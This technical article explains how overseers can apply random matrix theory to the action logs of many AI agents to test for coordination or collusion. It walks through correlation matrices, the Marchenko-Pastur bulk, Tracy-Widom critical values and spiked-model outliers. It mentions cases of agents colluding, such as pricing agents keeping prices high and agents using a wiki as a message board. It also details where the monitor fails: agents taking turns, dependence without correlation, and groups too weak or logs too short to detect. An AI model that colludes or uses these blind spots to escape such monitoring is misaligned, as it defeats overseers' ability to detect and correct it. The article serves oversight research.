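# Spectral outliers in random matrix theory as a test for coordinated behaviour among many deployed AI agents

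## From agents' action logs to a correlation matrix

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that acts on someone's behalf, for example by placing orders, editing code, posting messages or calling other software. Some operators run thousands of them at once. An overseer can see what the agents did, but mostly not why, and wants to know whether some of them are acting together. Random matrix theory, which studies large tables of random numbers, offers a relevant test. The overseer uses the action logs to calculate how strongly each pair of agents' actions is correlated, puts the results in a table called a correlation matrix, and computes a set of numbers from it called eigenvalues. The theory predicts the range of those eigenvalues when the agents' actions are unrelated. An eigenvalue outside that range, called a spectral outlier, is evidence that some agents' actions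 are correlated.

Eugene Wigner introduced random matrices into physics in the 1950s to describe the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei. Around the year 2000, physicists applied the same mathematics to correlations between stock returns, and later to internet and road traffic.

Overseers of AI agents already work from a partial view like this. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. They could read the posts, but for most of the sites they could not tell who was running the agents. Financial regulators worry about agents in trading. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the central bank will focus its tests on "herding", where many agents sell together and deepen a fall in prices.

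### A log of four agents

An action log records what each agent did and when. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) recommends that platforms log the messages between agents, their actions (bids, prices, calls to other software) and their reads and writes of shared memory. The eigenvalue test needs only the actions and their times.

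Suppose four agents buy goods on an online marketplace, and the marketplace counts each agent's orders per hour for eight hours. Each hour is one time bin.

| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 (+1) | 6 (+1) | 6 (+1) | 6 (+1) | 2 (−1) | 2 (−1) | 2 (−1) | 2 (−1) |
| B | 30 (+1) | 30 (+1) | 30 (+1) | 10 (−1) | 30 (+1) | 10 (−1) | 10 (−1) | 10 (−1) |
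| C | 3 (+1) | 3 (+1) | 1 (−1) | 3 (+1) | 3 (+1) | 1 (−1) | 1 (−1) | 1 (−1) |
| D | 5 (−1) | 5 (−1) | 9 (+1) | 9 (+1) | 9 (+1) | 5 (−1) | 9 (+1) | 5 (−1) |

Agent B places five times as many orders as agent A, but a difference in volume is not what the overseer is after. So the overseer standardises each series: subtract the agent's own average, then divide by its standard deviation, the typical distance from that average. The brackets hold the results. (The counts make the arithmetic easy, since every hour lies exactly one standard deviation above or below the average. Real logs are messier.)

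The correlation between two agents is the average, over all bins, of the product of their standardised values. For A and B, the product is +1 in six hours and −1 in two, so their correlation is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. The correlations between A and C and between B and C are also 0.5. Agent D agrees with each of the others half the time, so its correlations with them are 0. The correlation matrix is the table of these correlations, with 1s on the diagonal because every series correlates perfectly with itself.

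| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neuroscientists apply the same steps to recordings of nerve cells firing. In *Neuronal Assembly Detection and Cell Membership Specification by Principal Component Analysis*, Lopes-dos-Santos, Conde-Ocazionez and colleagues (2011) divided recordings into time bins, counted the spikes in each, standardised the counts and correlated them. In one simulation, 32 neurons fired independently over 8,000 bins, except that four of them fired together in 0.5% of the bins (about 40). Only one eigenvalue rose above the limit for independent neurons. The method can therefore detect rare joint events in count data, although these bursts were strong, six to nine spikes against an average of one.

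The overseer has to choose the width of the bins, and that choice affects the measured correlations. If B reacts to A's orders after ten minutes, hourly bins will usually put the action and reaction together, while one-minute bins will separate them. Stock prices show a similar effect. Bouchaud and Potters (2009) report in *Financial Applications of Random Matrix Theory* that correlations between returns grow with the time step, steeply from 5 to 30 minutes, then more slowly until they seem to level off after a few days. Narrow bins give more data points, but they may hide the coordination the overseer wants to measure.

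Each eigenvalue of the matrix is the variance (average squared distance from the mean) of a combined series, made by multiplying each agent's standardised series by a weight and adding the results hour by hour. The squares of the weights must add up to 1. The weights that give the largest variance form the first eigenvector, and that variance is the largest eigenvalue (da Silva, Mihara and colleagues, 2026, *Phase Transitions and Order Parameters in Correlation Matrices*). Each later eigenvector is the set of weights that gives the largest variance while keeping its combined series uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. Four agents give four eigenvectors, each with its own eigenvalue.

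In the toy log, the best weights are 0.577 (1/√3) for A, B and C and zero for D. Adding the series of A, B and C gives 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, −3, −3, −3. The squares of these average 6, and the weights divide that by 3, so the largest eigenvalue is 2. D alone gives an eigenvalue of 1. The other two eigenvalues are both 0.5 and correspond to differences among A, B and C, such as A minus B, which stay small because the two series mostly cancel out. Bouchaud and Potters treat the weights as a portfolio and the eigenvalue as its risk. Holding a bit of every stock is risky because the whole market can fall, whereas a portfolio that buys Coca-Cola and sells Pepsi hardly changes in value.

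The four eigenvalues add up to 4, because the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix always add up to the number of agents. Their average is therefore always 1, so if one is above 1, the others must average less than 1.

### Why the largest eigenvalue measures co-movement

Suppose k agents all have the same pairwise correlation ρ with one another and no correlation with anyone else. Add up their standardised series. The variance of the sum contains k variances of 1 and k(k − 1) correlations of ρ, so it equals k + k(k − 1)ρ. Equal weights whose squares add up to 1 must each be 1/√k, which divides the variance by k. For positive ρ, then, the group's eigenvalue is

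1 + (k − 1)ρ

and the group's other k − 1 eigenvalues are all 1 − ρ. Readers who know matrix multiplication can take the shorter route in *Isotropic Correlation Models for the Cross-Section of Equity Returns* (2024): every row of the group's table holds one 1 and k − 1 copies of ρ, so multiplying the table by a column of ones returns the same column, scaled by the row sum. In the toy log k = 3 and ρ = 0.5, which gives 2 again.

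The size of a correlated group affects its largest eigenvalue as much as the strength of the correlations does. Two agents with a correlation of 0.9 produce an eigenvalue of only 1.9, while a hundred agents with pairwise correlations of 0.05, too weak to notice in any single pair, produce one of 5.95. Da Silva and colleagues point out that weak correlations give a large eigenvalue when they run coherently through the whole system. The test can therefore find a large, weakly correlated group that comparing pairs would miss, but it will also react strongly to anything that slightly affects every agent, such as the working day.

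Real correlations are never all equal. The largest eigenvalue is a maximum over all weightings, including equal weights, so it is still at least 1 + (k − 1) times the group's average correlation. If the correlations vary little compared with their average, a theorem in *Generic Features in the Spectral Decomposition of Correlation Matrices* (2021) shows that the first eigenvector stays close to equal weights. *Correlation matrix of equi-correlated normal population* (Akama, 2022) compares the largest eigenvalue with the average correlation for share prices. For 429 stocks in the S&P 500 index from 2012 to 2021, the largest eigenvalue divided by the number of stocks was 0.38, while a separate and much slower method gave an average correlation of 0.29. The eigenvalue figure was higher for the whole set and for each of the eleven industry sectors, but the two figures varied together closely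 (adjusted R² of 0.99). The largest eigenvalue is therefore a good gauge of average co-movement even when the correlations are unequal.

Looking only for large eigenvalues does poorly with agents that take turns. If five bidding agents rotate so that exactly one of them bids in each round, every pair has a correlation of −0.25. The formula then gives an eigenvalue of 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0, and the group's other eigenvalues are only 1.25. Bid rotation is a classic cartel practice, and it produces an eigenvalue near zero rather than a large one, which is a reason to check both the smallest and largest eigenvalues.

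### Reasons for acting alike

For normally distributed series with equal correlation ρ, Akama also writes each agent's standardised action in a time bin as √ρ times a series common to all the agents, plus √(1 − ρ) times the agent's own noise. Any two agents share only the common series, so their correlation is √ρ × √ρ = ρ. The matrix is the same whether the common series is a price feed, a timetable or a ringleader's instructions.

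*Synchrony* means acting alike at the same time, whatever the cause. Thirty personal assistants that all try to book a restaurant table at nine in the morning are in synchrony. The correlation matrix measures only synchrony, which can arise in at least four ways.

A *shared input* is anything outside the agents that drives several of them at once, such as a prompt, a price, a news feed or a schedule. For example, if an airline cuts its fares overnight, the AI travel agents of fifty unconnected customers might all rebook within the hour. According to The Next Web's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, sees a danger in autonomous trading when the shared input is a market signal and agents all respond to it in the same way at the same moment.

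Agents have a *shared model* when the same or a similar underlying model makes them respond alike to the same situation. For example, two coding assistants at different firms might get the same error message and install the same package. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) summarises a study by the AI company Anthropic in which agents with the same model made correlated choices, so that one poor decision tended to repeat across many of them. A shared model produces synchrony only when a shared input arrives, by making more agents react to it in the same way. If the two assistants get the error on different days, their time-binned series need not correlate.

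*Mutual influence* is an effect of one agent's actions or messages on another agent's actions. For example, a scheduling agent moves a meeting, and five other agents rearrange their owners' diaries in response. Nothing improper has happened, but if the changes fall into the same bin, the six agents appear synchronized in the log.

*Collusion* means that agents work together for an advantage that those responsible for the system did not intend. For example, the pricing agents of two competing shops might keep the price of the same kettle high, so that their prices move together for as long as the arrangement lasts. Murtuza's *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) uses similar wording, cooperation for an advantage gained "in a way their developers did not intend", taken from the investigators of an incident in which agents used a German wiki as a message board. *Detecting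 Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) has a narrower definition, which requires communication (watching one another's past actions counts) and harm to agents outside the group. The broader definition suits an action log better, because the log may contain no messages and may not show who lost out. Agents can also collude without any explicit communication, as pricing programs did in simulations cited by Idowu and colleagues when they learned to charge more than the competitive price.

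These causes often occur together, since colluding agents influence one another and may well share a model. But the causes call for different responses. A regulator who sees forty agents sell in the same minute might want more variety among the agents if they were reacting to a price signal, and an investigation if they had arranged to sell together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists collusion separately from "homogeneity and correlated failures", but the correlation matrix does not distinguish between them.

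An overseer can use the eigenvalues to test whether a log contains more co-movement than noise would produce. Finding the cause of that co-movement requires further evidence, such as which agents share a model, what feeds they read and which acted first. Idowu and colleagues call distinguishing coordination from correlation the fundamental challenge in monitoring AI agents, because similar training data, architectures and surroundings can all produce behaviour that looks like coordination.

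### 200 agents and 800 time bins

A larger log might have N = 200 agents and T = 800 fifteen-minute time bins, covering a little over eight days. The ratio q = N/T is then 0.25, close to the 0.2 of a typical stock-market data set in Bouchaud and Potters (500 stocks over 2,500 trading days). Many finance papers use the inverse, Q = T/N, which is 4 here. Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues write this inverse as lowercase q.

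The matrix now covers 19,900 pairs of agents. Bouchaud and Potters distinguish the true correlations, which nobody observes, from the measured ones, which come from a log of limited length. Even if all 200 agents act independently, the measured correlations scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√T, or 0.035. At the usual 5% significance level, about a thousand pairs would look related by chance. (In the toy log, with its eight bins, the scatter is 0.35, so correlations of 0.5 among three agents are not evidence of coordination.) The noise also spreads out the eigenvalues, which would all equal 1 for unrelated agents with unlimited data. With 800 bins, they range from about 0.25 to 2.25, according to the Marchenko-Pastur law.

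If 20 of the 200 agents form a ring with a pairwise correlation of 0.3, their true eigenvalue is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, far above 2.25. If there is no ring, but a shared news feed gives every pair of the 200 agents a correlation of 0.03, the true eigenvalue is 1 + 199 × 0.03, or about 7.0. The two cases are nearly indistinguishable by their largest eigenvalue, but their eigenvectors differ. The ring's eigenvector has a weight of about 0.22 on each of the 20 agents and zero on the rest, while the feed's has about 0.07 on every agent. If only those 20 agents subscribed to the feed, and it gave them the same pairwise correlation as the ring, the eigenvectors would match as well.

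## The Marchenko-Pastur bulk: eigenvalues of agents that act independently

If the 200 agents in the running example act independently, their measured correlations differ from zero by only about 0.035, yet the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix spread from 0.25 to 2.25.

We can see why from the squared eigenvalues of a correlation matrix, which have the same sum as its squared entries. The 1s on the diagonal contribute 200. Each entry off the diagonal contributes about 1/800, but there are 39,800 of them (each of the 19,900 pairs appears twice), so together they add 49.75. The squared eigenvalues therefore average about 1.25, and the eigenvalues average 1, so the variance is about 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.5. In general the variance is q, which also follows from the relations between true and measured eigenvalues that Burda and Jurkiewicz derive in *Signal and Noise in Financial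 Correlation Matrices*.

The eigenvalues also spread out because the eigenvectors are chosen after seeing the data. If the overseer fixes a set of weights before looking at the log, the combined series will have a measured variance within about 0.05 of 1. The first eigenvector's 200 weights are chosen afterwards to make that variance as large as possible, so chance correlations in the data inflate it. Investors have the same problem. According to Bouchaud and Potters, the apparent risk of a portfolio optimised on past returns is √(1 − q) times the true risk of the best possible portfolio, or 0.87 times here.

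With less data, the sample eigenvalues spread much further from the true ones. Johnstone's *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* gives a typical sample of ten observations on ten unrelated variables. Its eigenvalues range from 0.003 to 3.07, although the true eigenvalues are all 1.

### Deriving the law

Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur found the distribution of these eigenvalues in 1967, for N and T both large and in a fixed ratio q. One way to derive it is to remove one agent and work out how its series relates to all the others. *Tracy-Widom law for the extreme eigenvalues of sample correlation matrices* (Bao, Pan and Zhou, 2011) contains the main parts of this derivation.

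Start with the function

m(z) = the average of 1/(λ − z) over all N eigenvalues λ

where z is a complex number. Put z = x + iη, with η small and positive. Each eigenvalue then adds η/((λ − x)² + η²) to the imaginary part of the sum, which as a function of x is a narrow peak at λ with area π. So the imaginary part of m, divided by π, is a smoothed histogram of the eigenvalues. For a very large matrix it becomes their density as η shrinks to zero, and the problem reduces to finding m.

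Call the correlation matrix W. The function m(z) is also the average of the diagonal entries of the inverse matrix (W − z)⁻¹, and there is one such entry per agent. A standard identity for inverting a matrix in blocks (the Schur complement) gives an agent's entry as

1 / (1 − z − S)

where S = yᵀBy. Here y is the agent's standardised series, scaled to length 1, and B is a T-by-T matrix built entirely from the other agents' series. S has a familiar meaning at z = 0, where it is the share of the agent's variance that a regression on all the other agents would account for.

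If y is independent of B, then for large T, S is close to the average of B's diagonal entries. That average is 1/T times the sum of λ/(λ − z) over the other agents' eigenvalues. Since λ/(λ − z) = 1 + z/(λ − z), it equals q(1 + zm), apart from a negligible error from leaving out one agent. At z = 0 this is q, which matches the chance fit in a regression with too many variables. With 800 observations, 199 irrelevant predictors "explain" about a quarter of the variance by chance.

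The same value of S applies to every agent, so m = 1/(1 − z − q − qzm), or

zq·m² + (z + q − 1)m + 1 = 0.

The equation is called self-consistent because m appears on both sides of the version before rearranging. It is a quadratic in m, with solutions

m = [1 − q − z ± √((z + q − 1)² − 4zq)] / (2zq).

For real z, m has an imaginary part only where the expression under the root (the discriminant) is negative, and eigenvalues can lie only there. The discriminant expands to z² − 2(1 + q)z + (1 − q)², which is zero at z = 1 + q ± 2√q. Those two points are the edges:

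λ₋ = (1 − √q)² and λ₊ = (1 + √q)².

Between them, for q below 1, the density is

ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πqλ)

and outside them it is zero.

With q = 0.25 the discriminant is z² − 2.5z + 0.5625, and the edges are 0.25 and 2.25. The density peaks at 0.45 and falls off slowly to the right, with about 45% of the eigenvalues above 1. A common rule of thumb in factor analysis is to count every eigenvalue above 1 as a real factor. An overseer who used this rule to detect shared behaviour would find 89 patterns even though the agents act independently.

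If the overseer has only 50 time bins for the same 200 agents, then q = 4. Data from 50 bins can vary in at most 50 independent directions, so at least 150 of the 200 eigenvalues are exactly zero. (Strictly it is 151, because subtracting each agent's average removes one more direction.) The other 50 must still add up to 200, so they average 4, and the formula puts them between (1 − 2)² = 1 and (1 + 2)² = 9. Bouchaud and Potters point out a symmetry between agents and bins that gives the same range. The 50-by-50 matrix of similarities between bins has the same non-zero eigenvalues, divided by q. Its ratio is 50/200 = 0.25, so its bulk runs from 0.25 to 2.25, and multiplying by 4 gives 1 to 9. A measured eigenvalue of 6 would be overwhelming evidence of correlation in the 800-bin log, but in the 50-bin log it falls within the range expected from independent agents.

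### The edge as a test

The edge at 2.25 is exact only for infinitely large matrices. With 200 agents, the largest eigenvalue falls slightly above or below it, so designing a test requires knowing how large this deviation typically is.

Bouchaud and Potters give a rough argument for how far the largest of N eigenvalues lies from the upper edge of the bulk. Just inside the edge, the density grows as the square root of the distance from it, so the fraction of eigenvalues within a distance d of the edge is proportional to d^(3/2). The largest eigenvalue should sit roughly where that fraction reaches 1/N, which makes d proportional to N^(−2/3).

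The full distribution at this scale is the Tracy-Widom law, which Craig Tracy and Harold Widom found in the 1990s for random symmetric matrices. The version for real-valued data has the distribution function

F₁(s) = exp(−½ ∫ₛ^∞ [u(x) + (x − s)u(x)²] dx)

where u solves u″ = xu + 2u³ and approaches a standard function, the Airy function, for large x. In practice one looks it up, as with the normal distribution. Its mean is −1.21 and its standard deviation 1.27, and a value above 0.98 has a probability of 5%. The left tail is much thinner than the right, because eigenvalues repel one another: for the largest to fall well inside the bulk, all the others would have to squeeze together.

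Johnstone (2001), in *On the distribution of the largest eigenvalue in principal components analysis*, proved that the law holds for the matrices that matter here, or nearly so. For independent normal series, T times the largest eigenvalue follows F₁ after subtracting a centre μ and dividing by a scale σ, where

μ = (√(T − 1) + √N)²

σ = (√(T − 1) + √N) × (1/√(T − 1) + 1/√N)^(1/3).

In the running example μ/T is 2.248 and σ/T is 0.0251. The 5% critical value is 2.248 + 0.98 × 0.0251, or about 2.27, and the 1% value (using 2.02 in place of 0.98) is about 2.30. Both are close to the edge, but an overseer who instead flagged anything above 2.25 would raise a false alarm in somewhat under a fifth of harmless logs. An eigenvalue of 2.4 lies six scale units above the centre and would arise by chance far less than once in a thousand logs, though it looks unremarkable on a plot.

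Johnstone checked the approximation on 10,000 simulated data sets with 100 series and 400 observations, the same q as here. The nominal 5% test gave false alarms 4.3% of the time, and the 1% test 0.8%. Ma (2008), in *Accuracy of the Tracy-Widom limit for the largest eigenvalue*, proved that a more careful choice of constants makes the error shrink faster as the matrix grows. Johnstone's later review gives one such choice, which replaces T − 1 and N with T − ½ and N − ½. In the running example, this moves the critical value from 2.273 to 2.272, a negligible change when monitoring 200 agents.

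For the 50-bin log, T is smaller than N, so the two swap places in the formulas. The 5% critical value is about 9.2, and the scale is 0.25, ten times as large as before. El Karoui showed in *On the largest eigenvalue of Wishart matrices with identity covariance* that the same centring and scaling remain valid even when N/T or T/N grows without limit, and found the approximation reasonable even when one dimension is small.

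The smallest eigenvalue follows the mirror image of the same law. With 200 agents and 800 bins, the 5% critical value at the lower edge is about 0.244. Agents who take turns would show up at this end of the spectrum. An overseer who tests both ends should use a stricter significance level at each, since two tests give two chances of a false alarm.

### What the law takes for granted

The derivation and the critical value rest on six assumptions, and some of them matter much less than others. (The fourth moment is the average fourth power of a series, and it is large or infinite when extreme values are common.)

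| Assumption | For the bulk | For the critical value |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are independent of one another | Zero correlation is enough if overall activity is steady | Zero correlation is enough under a stricter version of the same condition |
| Time bins are independent | Needed, with limited exceptions | Needed |
| All series have equal variance | Standardising ensures it | Standardising ensures it |
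| Actions are normally distributed | Dispensable | Dispensable |
| The fourth moment is finite | Dispensable | Needed, or very nearly |
| N and T are large | About 100 is ample | Reasonable even at 5 series and 5 observations |

The hypothesis under test is that agents act independently, but the test detects only correlation, and agents can coordinate without being correlated. *The necessary and sufficient conditions in the Marchenko-Pastur theorem* (Yaskov, 2015) discusses a counterexample that is easy to adapt to trading agents. In the adapted version, 200 agents are divided between two desks, and a coin toss in each bin decides which desk trades. The agents on that desk buy or sell at random while the others do nothing. The desks depend on each other, since one is active only when the other is idle. But no two agents' series are correlated, because knowing that one agent bought does not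 help predict the direction of anyone else's trade. The eigenvalues therefore follow the Marchenko-Pastur law, just as they would for 200 independent agents.

Dependence without correlation can also cause the opposite error. Yaskov proved that uncorrelated series can obey the law only if overall activity is steady, meaning that the average of all the agents' squared standardised actions is close to 1 in nearly every bin. An overseer can check this from the log. Trading agents that are all busy in some hours and all quiet in others will fail the check, even if each one chooses independently whether to buy or sell. Bouchaud and Potters analyse a model of stocks whose volatility rises and falls together. The bulk has no upper edge, and large eigenvalues appear although no two stocks are correlated. In this model, giving less weight to the turbulent days when estimating the correlations restores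 the standard bulk.

*Tracy-Widom law for sample covariance matrices under quadratic form concentration* (Chen and Lyu, 2026) gives the most general result on the critical value. It allows agents to depend on one another within a time bin, provided that they are uncorrelated and that weighted sums of products of their actions stay close to their expected values. (This is the stricter condition in the table.) The bins can have different distributions, but they must be independent of one another. Logs of real agents will often violate this independence because an agent's behaviour persists from one bin to the next, which widens the bulk. Drift and rare events also distort the bulk.

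Standardising gives every series a variance of 1, which meets the equal-variance condition, but dividing a series by its own measured standard deviation makes its entries slightly dependent. Johnstone warned in 2001 that the theorem therefore did not directly apply to correlation matrices, and suggested multiplying each standardised series by a random length as a workaround. Ten years later, Bao and colleagues proved the Tracy-Widom law for both ends of the spectrum of a correlation matrix, even when each agent has its own distribution. Their theorem requires more bins than agents, symmetric distributions with light tails, and a known mean of zero. For means estimated from the data, as in any real log, they proved the law only for normal series.

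The data need not be normally distributed, and mathematicians call this kind of result universality. The derivation above relied only on S settling down to an average, which happens for almost any independent entries, just as averages of almost any independent quantities become normal. Universality at the edge is harder to prove, but Féral and Péché (2008), in *The largest eigenvalues of sample covariance matrices for a spiked population*, could already cite the Tracy-Widom law for a broad class of symmetric, light-tailed data. The theorem of Bao and colleagues even covers series that take only the values +1 and −1. Agents whose logs record only "acted" or "did not act", each half the time, therefore give the same bulk and the same critical value as agents with bell-shaped data. Féral and Péché also note that a few genuinely correlated groups (spikes) leave the density of the bulk unchanged.

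Extreme values limit universality. For the bulk, identically distributed entries need only a finite variance. For the largest eigenvalue, *A necessary and sufficient condition for edge universality* (Ding and Yang, 2016) shows that the Tracy-Widom law holds if and only if s⁴ times the probability of an entry larger than s goes to zero as s grows. This condition is slightly weaker than a finite fourth moment. If it fails, a single very large entry can push the largest eigenvalue above any fixed level, however large the matrix.

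Action counts satisfy this condition because an agent can place only a limited number of orders in fifteen minutes. However, Bouchaud and Potters warn that heavy tails can mask the Tracy-Widom law in any finite matrix, even where it holds in the limit. Standardising helps somewhat because it fixes each diagonal entry at 1. One agent's burst of activity therefore cannot create a large eigenvalue by itself, although two or more agents that happen to burst in the same bin still can.

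A small matrix is the least serious of the overseer's problems. Burda and Jurkiewicz report that predicted spectra agree very well with measured ones for matrices of about 100 series or fewer. In the smallest case Johnstone simulated, with five series of five observations, the nominal 5% test gave false alarms 5.2% of the time. However, using the edge of the bulk as the cut-off is riskier when the matrix is small. In an example from Johnstone's review, with ten variables and ten observations, the largest eigenvalue is 4.25. This is above the edge of the bulk at 4, but unrelated variables would produce a value at least that high about 6% of the time.

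### Finding the edge by simulation

None of these theorems quite covers a typical action log, which has skewed counts, estimated means and sometimes fewer bins than agents. The overseer can instead simulate the null hypothesis by generating 200 independent series of 800 random numbers, standardising them, computing the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix, and repeating this a thousand times. The 5% critical value is the value that only 50 of the thousand eigenvalues exceed. Because of universality, the overseer doesn't need a detailed model of the agents. If the tails are not too heavy, normal random numbers will do, and the critical value should be close to 2.27.

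It is safer to compute the critical value from the agents' own data, by shuffling each agent's 800 counts separately and taking the largest eigenvalue of the result. Each shuffled series keeps its skew, its largest values and its share of zeros, but any alignment between agents is now accidental. If bursts coincide by chance often enough to raise the edge, they will also coincide in the shuffled data, and the critical value will rise to match. However, shuffling also destroys the order of events within each agent's series, so the critical value is still valid only for independent time bins. Agents that continue the same activity for hours can exceed it without coordinating.

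## Outlier eigenvalues: how large a coordinated group must be to show

With a critical value of 2.27, an overseer of 200 independent agents raises a false alarm in 5% of logs. The overseer can also miss a real group. A group of k agents with pairwise correlation ρ has a true eigenvalue of ℓ = 1 + (k − 1)ρ, which is above 1 for any positive ρ. But the overseer has only the measured eigenvalues, and if the group is too weak, the largest one behaves as it would with no group.

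The usual setting for this problem is the spiked model, which Johnstone proposed in 2001. Every true eigenvalue is 1 except for a few, the spikes, whose number stays fixed as N and T grow. With one spike, the true covariance matrix is

I + (ℓ − 1)vvᵀ

where I has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and v holds the weights of the group's eigenvector. Such a matrix arises when the group's members share a common series on top of their own noise, as the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains. (The group's other k − 1 eigenvalues, at 1 − ρ, leave no mark on the measured spectrum unless ρ is above √q.)

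Where the largest measured eigenvalue ends up depends on whether ℓ is above 1 + √q:

- if ℓ > 1 + √q, it settles near ℓ(1 + q/(ℓ − 1)), outside the bulk;
- if ℓ ≤ 1 + √q, it settles at the upper edge of the bulk, (1 + √q)².

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2004), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, discovered this transition for complex-valued normal data and conjectured that real data would have the same threshold. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, proved the conjecture for any q and any distribution with a finite fourth moment. Both results concern covariance matrices, but the overseer standardises each series first. Morales-Jimenez, Johnstone and colleagues (2018), in *Asymptotics of eigenstructure of sample correlation matrices for high-dimensional spiked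 models*, showed that standardising changes neither the threshold nor the position of the outlier.

In the running example, q = 0.25 and the threshold is 1.5. Twenty agents with a pairwise correlation of 0.1 have ℓ = 2.9, so they produce an outlier near 2.9 × (1 + 0.25/1.9) = 3.28, far above the critical value. If the overseer has only 50 bins, q is 4 and the threshold is 3, so the same 20 agents with the same correlation produce no outlier.

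Below the threshold, examining the largest eigenvalue more closely would not help. Féral and Péché proved that, for real data with symmetric distributions and light tails, this eigenvalue follows the same Tracy-Widom law as it would if there were no group.

### Why weak groups disappear

The position and the threshold both follow from the block inversion that produced the Marchenko-Pastur law. The first step is to rotate the 200 agents' series into 200 combined series, which leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. One is the group's series, weighted by v, with true variance ℓ. The other 199 are uncorrelated with it and have true variance 1.

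For the group's series, the diagonal entry of (W − z)⁻¹ is

1 / (ℓ(1 + h) − z)

where h is q times the average of λ/(z − λ) over the eigenvalues λ in the bulk. (It is the quantity S of the earlier derivation with its sign reversed.) This entry becomes infinite at an eigenvalue outside the bulk, so an outlier must satisfy

z = ℓ(1 + h).

The outlier is therefore the group's true variance multiplied by 1 + h. The gain h arises because some of the other 199 series correlate by chance with the group's series in this log, and the first eigenvector increases its variance by giving each of these a small weight.

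For an ordinary series, with variance 1, the self-consistent equation of the previous section gives a second relation between z and h:

z = (1 + h)(1 + q/h).

Setting the two expressions for z equal gives ℓ = 1 + q/h, or h = q/(ℓ − 1), and so

z = ℓ(1 + q/(ℓ − 1)).

The threshold follows from multiplying out the second relation, which gives z = 1 + q + h + q/h. For positive h, z is smallest at h = √q, where it equals (1 + √q)², the upper edge of the bulk. As z rises above this edge, h falls, so h is less than √q there. An outlier needs h = q/(ℓ − 1), which is less than √q only if ℓ − 1 is greater than √q. With 50 bins, the 20 agents would need a gain h of 4/1.9, or about 2.1, but h is less than 2 above the edge.

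The algebra is short but doesn't give an intuitive reason for the number 1 + √q. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché wrote that it came out of the details of the computation, and that their only intuitive explanation so far was a heuristic argument from a model of random paths.

The overseer can also run the formula backwards. If λ is the measured outlier, then x = ℓ − 1 is the larger root of

x² − (λ − 1 − q)x + q = 0.

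*Spurious Information in Large Markets* (2026), which applies the spiked model to finance, includes a proof, written in the proof checker Lean, of this inversion and the threshold identity. A measured eigenvalue of 3.28 gives x = (k − 1)ρ = 1.9. This fits 20 agents with a correlation of 0.1, 39 agents at 0.05, or three agents at 0.95 equally well. The overseer needs the eigenvector to tell these cases apart.

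### How long the log must be

Since ℓ − 1 = (k − 1)ρ and q = N/T, the condition ℓ > 1 + √q becomes a rule for the length of the log:

T > N / ((k − 1)ρ)².

Among 200 agents, a group of 20 with a correlation of 0.1 needs at least 56 fifteen-minute bins (14 hours) to produce an outlier eigenvalue. Five agents with the same correlation need more than 1,250 bins, about 13 days. A pair with a correlation of 0.5 needs more than 800 bins, so it is exactly at the threshold in the running example, which has 800.

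Halving the correlation between agents quadruples the number of data points needed to detect the group. This limits what an overseer can gain by cutting the same log into narrower bins. Bins a quarter as wide give four times as many data points, but if they halve the correlation, the group is no easier to detect.

The length required also grows in proportion to N, so unrelated agents in the log make a group harder to find. Among 2,000 agents, the same group of 20 would need 555 bins. Among 50 agents, it would need only 14. An overseer who has some reason to suspect 50 particular agents should therefore analyse them separately, provided the reason does not come from the same log. (Picking the 50 most correlated agents and then testing them would produce false alarms.)

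Sakuma and Valeau (2026) note in *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* that when T grows so much faster than N that N/T goes to zero, the threshold vanishes and every spike is visible. *Asymptotics of ultra-high-dimensional generalized spiked sample covariance matrix* (2026) extends the theory of outliers to the opposite case, in which the series outnumber the observations by an ever larger factor.

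Just above the threshold, a group is still easy to miss. The outlier starts at the edge of the bulk, and it varies from log to log. Its spread is of order 1/√T, larger than the Tracy-Widom spread of an eigenvalue at the edge. Morales-Jimenez and colleagues give a formula for this spread when the data are normal. For the 20 agents and 800 bins it is about 0.12, slightly less than the 0.14 for a covariance matrix, so the outlier at 3.28 lies about eight standard deviations above the critical value. The table follows the same group through shorter logs. (The last column is the squared overlap between the measured eigenvector and the true one, which the next part explains.)

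| Bins (T) | Threshold for ℓ | Upper edge | 5% critical value | Expected outlier | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 9.22 | none | 0 |
| 100 | 2.41 | 5.83 | 5.94 | 5.95 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4.06 | 4.43 | 0.47 |
| 400 | 1.71 | 2.91 | 2.95 | 3.66 | 0.68 |
| 800 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 2.27 | 3.28 | 0.82 |

With 100 bins, the expected outlier almost equals the critical value, so the overseer has roughly an even chance of detecting the group. With 200 bins, the chance is about 95%. A sensible length is therefore three or four times the minimum. These figures are approximate because the transition is gradual with only 200 agents.

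Still, the formula for an outlier's position is accurate for matrices of this size. Baik and Silverstein simulated 100 series of 200 observations built from random values of +1 and −1, much like a log that records only whether an agent acted. The true eigenvalues were all 1 except for 0.1, 3 and 4. The formula predicted outliers at 0.044, 3.75 and 4.67, and the simulation gave 0.050, 3.62 and 4.71.

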